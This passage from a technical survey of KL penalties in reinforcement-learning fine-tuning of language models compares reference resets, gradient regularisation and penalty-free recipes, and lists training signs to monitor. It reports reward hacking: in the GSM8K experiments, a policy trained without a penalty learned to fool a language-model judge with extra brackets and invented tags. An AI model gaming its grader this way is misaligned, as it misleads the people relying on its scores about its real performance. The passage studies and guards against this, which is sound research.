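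With a fixed reference, the policy can approach the best reward only if the penalty is weak, and a weak penalty does little to stop this decline. Resetting the reference allows a strong penalty, which makes each stage an easy problem, and the policy still progresses from stage to stage. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that the number of samples and steps needed by versions of PPO and GRPO with resets depends on how often the base model gives a best response. The proof covers policies that are linear in fixed pretrained features.

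This theory concerns the reward that training optimises, so it does not explain why resets brought more true reward at a similar proxy reward. Ackermann and colleagues attribute that to flatter optima. Within each stage, the gradient norm jumped and then fell, with most of the fall coming after the reward had levelled off. The reward model's errors on the policy's responses fell with it. This explanation implies that a reset should come well after the reward levels off. Longer stages did help, though 400 steps per stage took too much compute.

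The gains from resets may be specific to the task. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the same team found that resets did about as well as a tuned penalty towards a fixed reference for models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but worse for a model with 3 billion.

### Gradient regularisation

If flat optima are what matters, a run can seek them directly. Ackermann and colleagues drop the KL penalty and maximise

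$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \gamma\, \big\|\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\big\|^2$$

The argument for penalising the gradient norm is that reward-model errors often form sharp peaks, where a slight change to a response greatly changes its score. A policy on such a peak is sensitive to small changes in its weights, so the penalty steers training away from it.

The program computes the gradient, moves the weights a tiny step along it, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients, divided by the step size, approximates the gradient of the penalty term. In one set of runs, this increased the time for a policy update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

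The table compares the options for Qwen models. The AlpacaFarm columns show win rates against reference responses, and the GSM8K columns show accuracy on school mathematics when either a program or a small language model judged the answers during training.

| Regularisation | AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, 3B | GSM8K, program, 1.5B | GSM8K, model as judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 20.6% | 26.3% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
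| None | 21.7% | 44.2% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 27.6% | 52.8% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| KL penalty with resets | 27.1% | 49.2% | – | – |
| Gradient regularisation | 29.2% | 59.2% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Gradient regularisation ranked first in every column. It helped most with weak reward models, while resets did slightly better in the one AlpacaFarm run with a strong reward model. The GSM8K comparison is less fair because the team did not tune $\beta$ for it. The theory assumes continuous actions, whereas text is discrete, and a reward model could be wrong in a flat region. The method is promising for learned rewards, but the evidence comes from one team and from models of at most 3 billion parameters.

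### When to drop the penalty

The GSM8K columns also show that the value of a penalty depends on how answers are graded. When a program checked the answers, removing the penalty made almost no difference to the 1.5-billion-parameter model and raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 44.2% to 52.1%. When a language model was the judge, the policy trained without a penalty learned to confuse it with extra brackets and invented tags, and ended up far less accurate than before training.

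DAPO and the recipes that follow it drop the penalty for verifiable rewards. This lets the policy move as far as the task requires and removes the need to run a reference model. Lambert adds that reinforcement learning stays fairly close to its starting point even without a penalty, because it learns from the policy's own samples. He cites a study in which the KL from the starting model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much of its earlier abilities a model forgot.

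Several results nevertheless favour keeping a small penalty. Zhang and Ba needed one to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's weights. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, compared coefficients of 0 and 0.005 for 7-billion-parameter models. Without the penalty, entropy fell sharply, and scores on recorded steps predicted success on live tasks less reliably, which makes those scores less useful for choosing checkpoints.

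Kaddour also saw GRPO collapse at $\beta = 0$ when reward came only at the end of a response. But the KL penalty in that experiment measured divergence from the sampling policy, so the result supports limiting the size of each update rather than staying close to a fixed reference.

### Long runs with verifiable rewards

A long training run can make a model worse on new problems even when a reliable checker scores its answers. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with DAPO. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, but accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition peaked and then fell. They returned to the best checkpoint, made it the reference policy, and resumed training with different penalties.

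With $\beta$ at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the penalty only delayed the fall in accuracy. With $\beta = 1$, accuracy stayed stable but the model stopped improving. Using the original base model as the reference made performance deteriorate quickly, which is further evidence for updating the reference in long runs.

A stronger penalty greatly reduced the reverse KL from the reference but reduced the forward KL much less, so the policy still lost responses that the reference could give. Huang, Wu and colleagues attribute this to the reverse direction of the penalty, but that explanation is incomplete because their main runs used $k_3$ as a loss, whose average gradient on fresh samples is that of the forward KL. Runs with $k_2$ behaved the same way. Both estimators use only responses that the policy still produces, so a response it has stopped giving contributes nothing to the penalty.

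ARMOR adds one correct response from the reference policy to each training group, and optimises a mixture of the policy and the reference instead of the policy alone. This prevented the fall in accuracy and allowed further improvement.

### What recent open models use

The table lists the penalty for moving away from a reference policy in several open recipes. The entries for GLM-5, Kimi and TMax come from Lambert, and those for GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 come from Ackermann and colleagues.

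| Model | Penalty | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 0.001 | R1-Zero took a new reference every 400 steps |
| GLM-4.5, Olmo 3 (2025) | None | |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | Varies by domain | Weak or absent for mathematics |
| GLM-5 (2026) | None | Removed to speed up improvement |
| Kimi K2 to K3 (2025–2026) | None | Accounts of K2 differ |
| TMax (2026) | None | A small penalty made collapse milder but lowered the reward |

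Lambert states that the Kimi recipes have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy, while Ackermann and colleagues list Kimi K2 among the models that keep the penalty. They may be defining the penalty differently. According to Huang, Jiang and colleagues, the Kimi objective uses a squared loss to fit log-ratios between successive policies to rewards. This acts like a KL penalty whose reference resets continually, without a separate reference model.

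*DeepSeek-V3.2* is the clearest example of matching the penalty to the reward. Its single reinforcement learning stage covers reasoning, agent and general tasks. Reasoning and agent tasks use rule-based rewards, while a reward model scores general tasks against written criteria. The paper reports that different domains needed different penalties. The training method also corrects the $k_3$ estimate with an importance weight and discards responses with negative advantages once the policy has moved too far from the one that sampled them.

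That last measure limits the mismatch between the training and sampling policies, which matters most for agents. Lambert reports that TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a command-line terminal, became less stable when episodes exceeded ten turns but remained stable when they had fewer than five.

### Signs to monitor

Logging the KL from the original model is useful even when $\beta$ is zero or the reference changes during the run. Lambert shows a healthy run of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, trained without a penalty, in which the reward climbed steadily while the KL rose and then fluctuated. A KL far above that of similar runs usually means a bug or a broken model. The table lists suggested first responses to this and other signs.

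| Sign | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| KL jumps or far exceeds that of similar runs | A bug or a broken model | Stop, read some responses, and compare both programs' log-probabilities on the same text |
| Learned reward rises while an independent judge's score falls | Over-optimisation | Return to the best checkpoint, then raise $\beta$ or label new responses and retrain the reward model |
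| Accuracy rises on training problems and falls on new ones | Over-optimisation despite a correct checker | Return to the best checkpoint, make it the reference, and add new problems or correct reference responses |
| Reward stalls while the penalty is as large as the reward differences between responses | $\beta$ is too high or the reference is out of date | Reset the reference or lower $\beta$ |
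| Entropy or pass@k falls while the reverse KL stays steady | Diversity collapse | Check the policy's log-probabilities on stored reference responses, and train less on problems it already solves |
| Gradient norm rises together with a judge's score | The policy may be exploiting the judge | Read the highest-scoring responses, then try gradient regularisation or a stronger penalty |
| The training policy drifts from the sampling policy | Old samples or differences between programs | Generate new samples more often or mask the affected tokens, and leave $\beta$ alone |
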